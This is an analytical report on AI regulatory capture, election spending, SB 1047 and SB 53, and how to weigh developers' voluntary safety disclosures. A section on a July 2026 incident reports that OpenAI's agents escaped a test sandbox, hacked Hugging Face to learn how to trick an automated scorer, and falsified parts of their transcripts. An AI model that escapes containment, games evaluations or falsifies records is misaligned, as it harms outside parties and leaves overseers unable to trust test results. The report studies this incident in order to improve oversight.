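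Several of the mechanisms also fall outside the definition of capture. A developer that breaks copyright law may be doing something wrong, but it hasn't influenced an official unless it also persuades someone to change the law or ignore the breach. Exaggerating what a product can do is similar. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs or identify what causes it, although they write of its "breadth and depth" and urge policymakers to treat it as an emergency. Their list is most useful for showing an investigator where to look in the third step. Neither study compares a policy with a standard of the public interest, so neither can establish that a particular decision was captured.

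### What lobbying and election spending can show

The number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, and industry hired 85% of those active in 2023, according to figures that Wei and colleagues cite. In Brussels, 77% of the meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission registered that year were with industry. These counts measure how much policymakers were exposed to industry influence, but they don't measure how that influence affected policy.

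Lobbying records can also hide a company's position. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees said that trade associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI, and others thought the largest members had more control over what the associations did. A developer can therefore support a bill under its own name while an association it helps fund opposes it, and an investigator who reads only the company's letters will miss that opposition.

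Since 2025, AI companies and their investors have also spent heavily on elections. By late September 2026, they and their leading figures had given over $180 million to political groups connected to the industry, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). But this total includes donors with opposing aims. The network Leading the Future wants a national framework in place of state AI laws, according to Gold's *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (2025). Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First supports candidates who want stricter regulation. Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First's fundraising arm, about half of what that arm had raised, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

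| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main aim | Light national rules in place of state laws | Stricter regulation of AI |
| Spending on the 2026 midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

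The figures in the table come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published shortly after the November election. Totals for these groups vary because much of the money passes through several committees. Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* (2026) points out that Leading the Future's main committee had paid out $52 million by mid-October, $47 million of it to other committees. Adding those transfers to what the other committees then spent counts the same money twice.

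Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence on voters, because it supported many candidates in safe seats. Most of its candidates in competitive races lost, according to WIRED reporting summarised in Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites The Intercept's count that the two networks together put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races.

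Supporting a likely winner can still be worthwhile for a donor who wants access to lawmakers. NDTV Profit notes that such access is especially useful for blocking federal legislation, which has to pass both chambers and avoid a veto. But a politician who receives this support may still disagree with the donor. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who became Florida's governor-elect and then came out in favour of state AI regulations that the group's donors oppose.

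Spending can also influence politicians who receive none of it. Carpenter and Moss include models in which companies threaten officials with political retaliation. Bores, a state legislator who wrote New York's frontier AI law, lost his primary in June, and other legislators could have concluded that writing such laws is dangerous. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of the industry, told WIRED that Leading the Future was trying to intimidate them. The defeat is weak evidence that money can intimidate legislators, because Public First spent almost twice as much in support of Bores. Leading the Future also lost a planned $25 million donation from Brockman, who withdrew it after many OpenAI employees objected. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, thinks members of Congress are now more afraid of voters, two-thirds of whom said in an exit poll that AI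 will do more harm than good.

The new Congress hasn't met yet, so none of this spending has produced a federal law we could test. A national law that overrode state AI laws would be a natural candidate. Carpenter and Moss describe how federal banking regulators ruled in the 1990s and early 2000s that state mortgage laws did not apply to national banks and federal thrifts, and they treat such preemption as one way capture can weaken regulation. Whether a federal AI law would weaken regulation depends on what replaces the state rules. Researchers who want to test this later should record now what each winning candidate has said about preemption, because a vote is evidence of influence only if the member might otherwise have voted differently.

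The same test should apply to Public First. If Congress passes the rules Anthropic prefers, the company's $40 million will be evidence of intent and action, but not of harm to the public.

### California from SB 1047 to SB 53

Scott Wiener, a California state senator, wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53. The legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which requires less of developers. The case has drawn two opposite accusations. The first is that developers killed a strong bill and then accepted a weak one, which would be weak-rule capture. The second, which would be entry-barrier capture, came from David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state regulation that he said was harming start-ups.

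No earlier statute on frontier AI could serve as a standard for the public interest. The best substitute is probably the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, published in June 2025 by a group of experts whom Governor Newsom appointed. It favoured public disclosure of safety practices, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and independent third-party assessment.

Even this standard isn't fully independent of the dispute. Newsom announced the group when he vetoed SB 1047, and one of its leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed the bill. Andreessen Horowitz, which also opposed it, had invested in an AI company she founded. This doesn't make the report wrong, and some of its recommendations went further than many companies wanted. But a critic who thinks the state should be able to hold developers to a standard of care, not just learn what they do, would choose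 a different standard and could reach a different conclusion.

**The change in policy.** The texts of the two measures show what happened to the main duties.

| | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with annual revenue above $500 million |
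| Central duty | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, and don't release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of it | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on new models |
| Shutdown | Be able to shut the model down fully | No such duty |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Safety incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
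| Penalties | Up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, for a first violation that causes harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Whistleblowers | Protected | Protected |

For a model trained with $500 million of computing power, the maximum penalty in the first column is $50 million, which is fifty times the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The change in the central duty matters at least as much. A court could have asked under SB 1047 whether the developer had been careful enough, whereas the main questions under SB 53 are whether the developer published a framework and followed it. A company can therefore limit its obligations by promising little in its framework.

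Whether this counts as a move away from the public interest depends on the baseline. SB 53 is weaker than SB 1047 in most respects, but before it California had no law of this kind. In Carpenter and Moss's terms, this would be weak capture at most, unless SB 53 does more harm than good. SB 53 includes the disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protection in the expert report, but not the independent assessment. A July 2025 draft would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but the legislature removed the requirement in September, a few weeks before Newsom signed the law. The lack of independent assessment is the clearest departure from the expert report, though comparing SB 53 with SB 1047 would suggest a larger one.

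**What the developers asked for.** In July 2024 Anthropic wrote that it would support SB 1047 if Wiener amended it. The company objected to a new state agency for frontier models and to enforcement before any harm had occurred. In August the legislature removed the agency, limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before harm, and replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with one to take "reasonable care". Wiener said the amendments addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and others in the industry. Amodei then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he wasn't certain. A year later, Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before the legislature passed it.

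In August 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in a letter to its sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, arguing that Congress should make such rules and that the bill could drive talent out of California. A year later, it asked Governor Gavin Newsom to treat companies as complying with state requirements if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or an agreement with the federal testing centre. The narrower SB 53 lets the state accept a suitable federal standard in place of its own incident-reporting rules.

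Google and Meta also opposed SB 1047, and Meta argued that it would discourage developers from releasing open models. Elon Musk, who owned xAI, said California should probably pass the bill. Meta called SB 53 a positive step after Newsom signed it.

The evidence of industry influence is close to complete only for the August 2024 amendments. We have the company's request, the matching change in the text, and the explanation from the bill's author. But Newsom vetoed the amended bill, so these changes never took effect, and at most they became the starting point for what followed. We know that most of the large developers asked for the veto and got it. We also know who benefited from the removal of the audits in 2025, but you can't tell from a bill's successive drafts who asked for each change.

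**Other explanations.** Newsom argued in his veto message that SB 1047 could give the public a false sense of security because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. A year later he signed a law that also focuses on the largest models and ignores where they are used, so it's hard to believe that these objections were his only reason for the veto. Industry pressure could explain why he vetoed one bill and signed the other, but so could the expert report, or a judgement that these flaws matter less in a law that mainly requires disclosure.

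Opposition to SB 1047 also came from well beyond the companies, including from Nancy Pelosi, other Democratic members of Congress from California, and some academic researchers. A governor may reasonably weigh jobs and tax revenue from the state's largest industry, and Carpenter and Moss count this among the alternatives to capture. They also think deregulation is less likely to meet their definition of capture when elected politicians carry it out than when an agency does it quietly, because voters can remove the politicians. Wiener needed a bill that Newsom would sign, so he may have dropped the audits to avoid another veto without any company asking him to.

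The claim of weak-rule capture is therefore plausible but unproven. Companies tried to weaken the rules and succeeded at least once, but the public evidence doesn't show that they caused the veto or the loss of the audits. Messages between lobbyists and the governor's staff would help settle that. The evidence also doesn't show that SB 1047 would have served the public better, which is harder to establish because nobody can observe what would have happened under it.

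The evidence for Sacks's accusation is weaker. Anthropic supported SB 53, but most of the law's duties fall on companies with revenue above $500 million. That excludes nearly all start-ups, so the law does little to keep out newcomers. It also added little to the costs of Anthropic and its largest competitors, because they were already publishing safety frameworks.

A single law also can't show that an industry "consistently or repeatedly" got its way. New York offers a second case, where the legislature passed a stronger version of Bores's RAISE Act in June 2025 and Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it that December on condition of amendments that brought it close to SB 53. Two governors weakening bills after lobbying by many of the same companies is more suspicious than one. But Hochul could also have wanted consistent rules across the two states, a reasonable goal that makes compliance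 cheaper. It would be stronger evidence of capture if a state adopted weaker rules without gaining this consistency.

Wiener has since benefited from political spending too. Public First transferred $3 million to a committee that supported his successful campaign for Congress, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. The transfer came after he had written both bills, so it can't have caused them. It may affect what he does in Congress, although he held similar views before the group helped him.

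### When the accusation is a form of lobbying

An accusation of capture can be an attempt to influence policy. It suggests that a rule is illegitimate without the accuser having to show that the rule is bad. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* points out that researchers have been unable to find an objective way to identify capture, and calls for more study of how people use the idea in practice. Wei and colleagues cite research on Boston, where claims of regulatory capture helped legitimise the deregulation of the city's ride-for-hire industry.

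When Sacks accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, he wanted federal law to override state AI laws, which is easier to argue for if the state laws are the product of one company's scheme. Advocates of stricter rules can misuse the term too, by treating every amendment that a company requested as proof of capture. The August 2024 amendments made SB 1047 more acceptable to Anthropic, but they might also have made it a better bill.

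Carpenter and Moss observe that casual claims of capture often come with demands to abandon a regulation instead of reforming it, so it helps to ask the accuser which clause the industry changed and what that clause should say instead. In California, someone who believes that companies had the audit requirement removed can ask the legislature to restore it. The legislature can judge that proposal on its merits even if nobody finds out who wanted the requirement removed.

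## Weighing a developer's voluntary disclosures as evidence

Whether California needs an audit requirement depends partly on how much outsiders can already learn from the documents developers publish. A system card records what a company was willing to report on a certain date, so readers can hold the company to it later. It can also give good evidence that a model can do something dangerous, because one success proves the ability. Proving that a model is safe is much harder, because a model that fails to break into a computer ten times might succeed on the eleventh attempt, and the developer may not have reported every test it ran.

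Omissions are the hardest problem for a reader, because a system card can give a wrong overall impression even when every result in it is accurate. Economists' research on when companies reveal bad news helps readers decide what to infer from an omission.

### Why silence should be bad news

In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed, in separate papers, that sellers who know the quality of their products may reveal it even if no law requires it. Buyers suspect that a silent seller is hiding poor quality, so every seller except the worst gains by disclosing.

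Suppose five developers each know how safe their own model is on a scale from 0 to 100, and the scores are 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. Customers know these five numbers but not which developer has which. If nobody publishes, customers assume every model scores the average, 50, so the developers with 90 and 70 do better by publishing. The three silent developers now average 30, which gives the one with 50 a reason to publish. That leaves an average of 20, so the developer with 30 publishes too. Only the worst developer stays silent, and customers can work out that its score is 10.

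Economists call this unravelling. If it happened reliably in AI, voluntary disclosure would be about as good as compulsory disclosure, and a regulator could treat any gap in a system card as a bad result. But the argument assumes that developers can't lie, that publishing costs nothing, that customers know the developer has the information, and that customers draw the right conclusion from silence. The last three assumptions often fail. The first is fairly reasonable, since a false statement can lead to lawsuits and California forbids frontier developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

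### Why developers can stay silent anyway

Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that a company can keep quiet without looking guilty if outsiders can't tell whether it has the information. Suppose 20% of models are unsafe in some respect, and 30% of the unsafe models and 95% of the safe ones pass a test for the problem. The developer publishes a pass and hides a fail. If readers know the developer ran the test, silence means the model failed, and the chance that it is unsafe rises from 20% to 78%. If readers think there was a 50% chance that the developer ran the test, silence raises the chance to only 29%, because a silent developer may never have tested the model.

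A list of the tests a developer ran would be useful even without the results, because readers could count each missing result against the company. But the list would also give developers a reason not to run tests that might embarrass them, unless someone else decided which tests they had to run.

Publishing can also harm a developer, because detailed results may help rivals or attackers and an admission may help someone suing the company. Suppose that for each of the five developers this harm is equivalent to losing 25 points. The developers with 90 and 70 still publish, but the one with 50 would raise its rating by only 20 points, from the silent group's average of 30. It stays silent along with the two worst, so customers can't distinguish a mediocre model from a dangerous one.

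Readers may also be too trusting. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this in a laboratory experiment, described in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* One participant saw a secret number and decided whether to show it to another, who had to guess it. The first earned more if the guess was high, and the second earned more if it was accurate. Those who saw the numbers tended to show high ones and hide low ones. Hiding low numbers earned them more because the guessers were not suspicious enough when shown nothing.

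The laboratory volunteers who guessed hidden numbers became more sceptical when they repeatedly learned what the numbers had been. Readers of system cards rarely get this feedback, because results a company never publishes usually stay unknown. A regulator's staff should do better than the volunteers, but they would also benefit from rereading old system cards after an incident to see what was missing.

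### One good result out of five

Selective reporting is harder to notice than silence because the company does publish something. The test from the earlier example shows how much difference it makes. Before any testing, the chance that the model is unsafe is 20%. If the developer chooses one test in advance and the model passes, there are two ways this could have happened:

- The model is unsafe and passed anyway: 20% × 30% = 6%.
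- The model is safe and passed: 80% × 95% = 76%.

The chance that a model which passed is unsafe is therefore 6 ÷ 82, or about 7%.

Now suppose the developer runs five independent tests and publishes only the best result. An unsafe model fails all five only 17% of the time (0.7⁵), so the developer of an unsafe model will have a pass to publish 83% of the time. A safe model almost always passes at least one. After a published pass, the chance that the model is unsafe is 16.6 ÷ 96.6, or about 17%, barely lower than before the testing. With ten tests it would be over 19%.

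| What readers learn | Chance that the model is unsafe |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% |
| It passed one test chosen in advance | 7% |
| It passed at least one of five tests | 17% |
| It passed all five | Less than 0.1% |
| It passed exactly four of the five | 3% |
| It passed exactly three | 61% |
| It passed exactly one | More than 99.9% |

The public is best served if the developer runs all five tests and publishes every result. Even a record with one failure is more reassuring than a pass on a single test chosen in advance. But if the model passed only one test and the developer published only that result, it would look the same as an honest pass, even though the full record would show that the model is almost certainly unsafe.

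These figures assume that the tests are independent, but real tests often share weaknesses. For example, a model that recognises when someone is testing it may behave well every time. Five passes are then weaker evidence than the table suggests, though hiding some results also does less harm.

Developers can also choose the prompts, the model version, the number of attempts and the definition of a pass. These choices can bias the results even if nobody is dishonest. After a bad result, a team might look for faults in the test, find a real one and discard the test, though it would never have checked after a good result. Developers can prevent this by naming the test and the pass mark beforehand, and a safety framework is a natural place to do it.

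Another solution is for someone other than the developer to choose the tests. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a tracker from Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, which runs 17 benchmarks on models from different companies. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8%, while the rate for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash was 62.8%. But Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material it processed. Each company could look like the leader if it chose which result to publish. Gray Swan says it funds these public tests itself and controls the findings, although it also develops benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it ranks.

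### How much developers disclose

In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies' disclosures on 100 indicators, ranging from training data to a model's effects after release. Seven companies supplied their own reports, and the researchers gathered public information on the other six. The average score was 41 out of 100.

That is down from 58 in 2024, but the years aren't directly comparable because Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* set stricter criteria for several indicators in 2025 and scored four companies for the first time. Some of the decline reflects less disclosure, though. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024, but not in 2025.

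The largest developers in the index, the five members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI), all scored in the middle, contrary to what the unravelling argument predicts. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to be highly transparent. Most companies publish test results, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat the test. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, so readers can't tell whether a model had effectively seen the questions beforehand.

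Asking specific questions seems to help. In 2024, when the researchers first asked companies to submit reports, the companies released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. We would expect this from Dye's argument, because a company that leaves a direct question unanswered can't easily claim that it wasn't asked.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, assessed 16 companies that had made eight commitments to the Biden administration. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked these against what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. Two researchers scored every company separately and initially disagreed on 24% of the decisions, partly because the commitments were vague.

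A low score doesn't show that a company broke its word, because only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish. But the pattern of disclosures is informative. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which helps to sell them. OpenAI, which had the highest score, got no credit for reporting its models' limitations. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing non-public information with the government.

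Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need to copy the model. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Eleven companies scored zero and none met all three indicators, so the average can't have been above 21%, and 17% is probably right. Wang and colleagues accept that complete openness about security could weaken it. A company's silence about how it protects weights is therefore weaker evidence of a problem than silence about a model's test results.

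The third measure relies more on judgement. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven reviewers graded nine companies using public documents and a company survey. They gave Anthropic a B+ for information sharing, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−, Meta a D+, and the other five a D or D−. The top three scored lower for risk assessment, where each received a C+. The institute campaigns for stricter AI rules, and one reviewer runs an advocacy group with similar aims. The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

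| | Transparency Index | White House commitments | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | December 2025 | August 2025 | July 2026 |
| Companies | 13 | 16 | 9 |
| Method | 100 indicators | 30 yes-or-no indicators | Expert grades, informed by 37 indicators |
| Highest | IBM, 95 out of 100 | OpenAI, 83% | Anthropic, B+ for information sharing |
| Lowest | xAI and Midjourney, 14 | Apple, 13% | DeepSeek and Mistral, D− for information sharing |

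A company's ranking depends heavily on what is being scored. IBM scored 95 on the Transparency Index but only 53% on the White House commitments. OpenAI came first on those commitments but second to last on the Transparency Index among the six companies it had followed since 2023. A regulator citing one of these scores should check that it covers the kind of information at issue.

None of the three measures can establish that the disclosures are true. Companies can also change their commitments. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached certain danger levels. A safety framework is evidence of what a company currently intends, so readers need copies of earlier versions to see what has changed.

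### When a company admits something damaging

A company has little reason to invent facts that harm it, so an admission usually deserves more weight than a reassurance. American courts similarly accept some second-hand statements because the speaker would be unlikely to say something so damaging to themselves unless it was true.

A developer's admission is strong evidence only if making it harms the developer. A developer that describes its model as dangerously good at hacking may also be advertising to customers and investors. It loses more by admitting that it failed to notice what the model was doing. An admission is also weaker evidence if the information was about to come out anyway, or if the company concedes a small failure to distract from a larger one.

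OpenAI's statements about a cyberattack in July 2026 contain both kinds of admission, and outside researchers investigated part of the attack. OpenAI was using the ExploitGym benchmark to measure how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. Some of the agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible.

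In its first account, OpenAI (2026) called the attack an "unprecedented cyber incident, involving state-of-the-art cyber capabilities". This account was embarrassing for the company but flattering to its models. On 26 August, OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, released their findings the same day in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

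### Comparing the accounts of the attack

OpenAI first said that its models had attacked Hugging Face to obtain the test's solutions. METR and Redwood found that the models had attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. *Brief independent investigation* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the models had developed a cheat that worked on every task, but they believed that the scorer would also check how they had found each answer.

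In its August account, OpenAI moved towards the outside researchers' explanation but did not fully adopt it. It acknowledged that most of the agents already had the right answer and were trying to satisfy a check that, as it turned out, OpenAI's version of the test didn't contain. But it still described looking up solutions online as a primary driver of the attack.

A model that learns to deceive its evaluators is a bigger problem for system cards than one that steals the answers to a single test, because it could cheat on every test. METR and Redwood also found that agents had successfully falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Developers use records like these to write their system cards, so a model that can alter them could lead an honest company to publish a false result. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*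 reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results.

The accounts also differ on how much OpenAI knew. In July the company wrote that its own security team had discovered the activity. In August it admitted that an internal team had seen agents using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet in late May. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's announcement. On 17 July OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

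| | OpenAI, 21 July | OpenAI, 26 August | METR and Redwood, 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the agents attacked | To obtain test solutions | To find solutions and pass a check they wrongly expected | Mainly to learn how to trick the scorer |
| Earlier warnings | Not mentioned | A team saw unauthorised messages and internet access in late May | Outside the investigation |
| How OpenAI found out | Its security team noticed unusual activity | An alert on 19 July, which it connected to Hugging Face the next day | Outside the investigation |

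The July statement was accurate but incomplete, and few readers would have guessed from it that OpenAI had missed the attack for a week. The company was still investigating, so it may not yet have known about the warnings in May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the later technical report shows that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them.

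The admission about May is strong evidence because it damages OpenAI and reveals something outsiders would have struggled to discover. OpenAI's explanation is less convincing. OpenAI says the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know about the message board. This may well be true, but it isn't an admission against the leaders' interest, because it makes the failure look like poor communication instead of a decision to ignore a warning.

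METR and Redwood can't settle the matter, because OpenAI limited their investigation to 26 June to 13 July and excluded its own response. They also didn't see OpenAI's report before publication, so they couldn't confirm its claims. Even where the two reports agree, both rely on transcripts from OpenAI, though METR and Redwood examined about 1,300 of them, including the agents' reasoning. Hugging Face's report is a better check on what happened inside its own systems because the company had separate records. OpenAI could also redact METR and Redwood's report, but they stated that the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

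Some of OpenAI's claims are still hard to check. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack as unsafe. This is reassuring to customers, but nobody outside the company appears to have tested it. A fair test would run those safeguards, as they were in early July, on transcripts of the attack mixed with harmless ones, and count both detections and false alarms. Forlini also notes that OpenAI didn't publish the prompt it had given the agents, so outsiders can't judge whether the instructions encouraged them to succeed by any means.

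OpenAI still disclosed more than it had to, and a regulator should want other companies to do the same. But that autumn the company fired three safety employees, including Tomek Korbak, the technical contact for the outside investigation. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports his claim that OpenAI dismissed him because of how he communicated with METR. OpenAI says that the three mishandled sensitive information and that it doesn't fire people for raising concerns. If other employees believe Korbak, they may share less with outsiders next time, even if OpenAI's account is correct.

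### The dispute over OpenAI's economic research

The Hugging Face accounts concern an event that outsiders already knew about. It is harder for outsiders to tell whether a company is withholding research they have never heard of. Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* summarises a Wired report that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing work on the harm AI might do to the economy. Wired's four sources said at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team had left in frustration. One of the two, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that the team was turning away from real research and becoming the company's propaganda arm.

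Soon afterwards Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the company should "build solutions" as well as publish research on hard subjects. He wrote that he wasn't against discussing those subjects, but that OpenAI had to take responsibility for outcomes because it was putting the technology into the world. An anonymous economist who had worked with OpenAI claimed that it was increasingly publishing research that glorified its products.

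If the accusation is true, OpenAI engaged in what Wei and colleagues call information management. It could do this without publishing a false paper, for example by running five sound studies and publishing only the two with encouraging results. Kwon's memo is useful evidence because it comes from management rather than a critic. It suggests that OpenAI considered its own role when deciding what research to do, but it doesn't show that anyone suppressed a finding. Cunningham knew the team from the inside, but Landymore's summary doesn't identify a completed study that OpenAI refused to release. The accusation of selective publication is therefore plausible, but the evidence for it is incomplete.

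Medicine has a partial solution to selective publication. Drug companies used to publish favourable clinical trials and leave out others, so in 2005 leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials before enrolling patients. An AI developer could keep a similar public register of its economic and safety studies, listing each study's question, its start date and whether the developer had published the results. Readers could then see how many studies were unpublished, and the developer wouldn't have to reveal confidential findings.

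### Ranking disclosures by how far outsiders can check them

The table starts with the disclosures that outsiders can check most fully.

| Rank | What the developer discloses | How an outsider can check it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The text of a safety framework, or the behaviour of a model that the public can use | Read it or test it directly |
| 2 | An event that also left records at another organisation | Compare the two sets of records |
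| 3 | Internal records that outside evaluators have examined | Read the evaluators' findings, allowing for limits on their access |
| 4 | All the results of tests that the developer named in advance | Compare them with the earlier list, but trust the developer to have run the tests properly |
| 5 | Results that the developer selected afterwards | Repeat the test, if the developer gives enough detail and the model is available |
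| 6 | Internal decisions, unpublished research, and claims about what safeguards would have done | Very little, without help from employees or a legal power to demand records |

A developer can raise a test result from the fifth rank to the fourth with almost no effort by publishing its list of tests before running them. Reaching the third rank requires giving outsiders access, which companies have more reason to resist.

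The ranks apply to individual claims, and one document can contain claims of different ranks. In OpenAI's August account, the claim about the break-in at Hugging Face belongs in the second rank and the claim about the agents' motives in the third. The claims about the warnings in May and about product safeguards both belong in the sixth, but the one about the warnings is more credible because OpenAI had strong reasons to leave it out.

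## Turning company practice into binding rules

A developer that publishes its list of tests in advance cannot leave out a bad result later, which puts it at a disadvantage to rivals that publish no list. A law can remove this disadvantage by imposing the same duty on all developers. When lawmakers in California, New York and Europe wrote such duties, they borrowed heavily from the safety frameworks that the largest developers had already published.

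### How company policies became law

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023. It consisted mainly of conditional promises, such as a promise to introduce stricter safeguards if a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including Amazon, Google and Meta, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable and to assess whether their models had crossed them (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024, *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*). They also agreed to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds. No government could penalise a company for breaking these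 promises.

California made part of this practice compulsory with SB 53. In the bill's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature called publishing a framework "an industry best practice" but said that not all developers were reporting consistently or sufficiently. Since January 2026, a large frontier developer has had to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework covering ten subjects. These include its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its protection of model weights, its use of outside assessors and the risks of models it uses only internally. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that developers that already disclose the required assessments in their system cards count as complying.

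The original version of New York's RAISE Act also banned releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of severe harm, but the amended act follows California's approach. The EU's Code of Practice also requires companies that sign its safety chapter to write a framework, follow it and report on each model.

Anthropic (2026) says the principles behind its policy helped inform all three regimes. The company has an interest in saying so, but *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, also describes company frameworks as a foundation for these rules. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's.

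### Holding a firm to its own plan

This approach is usually called management-based regulation. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish it from two older approaches by the stage of a firm's work at which the regulator steps in. A technology standard specifies the method a firm must use, a performance standard specifies the result it must achieve, and a management-based rule requires it to study its own hazards and plan how to control them.

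| | Technology standard | Performance standard | Management-based rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food safety example | Heat milk to 72°C for 15 seconds | Keep *Salmonella* in meat samples below a limit | Work out where contamination could occur and write a plan to control it |
| Possible AI example | Store model weights on computers with no internet connection | Refuse 99% of dangerous requests in a government test | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
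| Works best when | Firms are alike and their technology is stable | The regulator can measure the result cheaply | Neither is true |
| Main weakness | It becomes outdated | Firms may prepare for the test instead of reducing the danger | Firms decide how much to promise |

AI fits the last column well. Developers change their methods every few months, so a method fixed by rule would soon be out of date. A regulator also can't measure safety by counting catastrophes, because even one is unacceptable. Coglianese and Lazer make a similar point about chemical accidents, which are rare and which no laboratory test can predict.

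But many of their examples come from industries with thousands of sites. The American rule on chemical accidents at work covers more than 25,000 facilities, far too many for officials to approve every plan in advance. Canada approves fish processors' safety plans before they take effect, while the United States doesn't, apparently because its Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lacks resources. Only about a dozen AI companies have published frameworks, so an AI regulator could read each one closely before it took effect. The better argument against requiring approval is that officials could use it, like a licence, to keep out newcomers.

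A legislature also has to decide whether to require firms to write a plan, carry it out, or both. In Massachusetts, firms that use large quantities of toxic chemicals must write plans for using less, but they don't have to follow them. About 80% of the facilities in one survey said they had carried out at least some of the projects in their plans anyway, presumably because planning had shown them ways to save money. Compulsory testing could similarly lead an AI developer to improve its security without being required to, if the tests showed how easily someone could steal its model.

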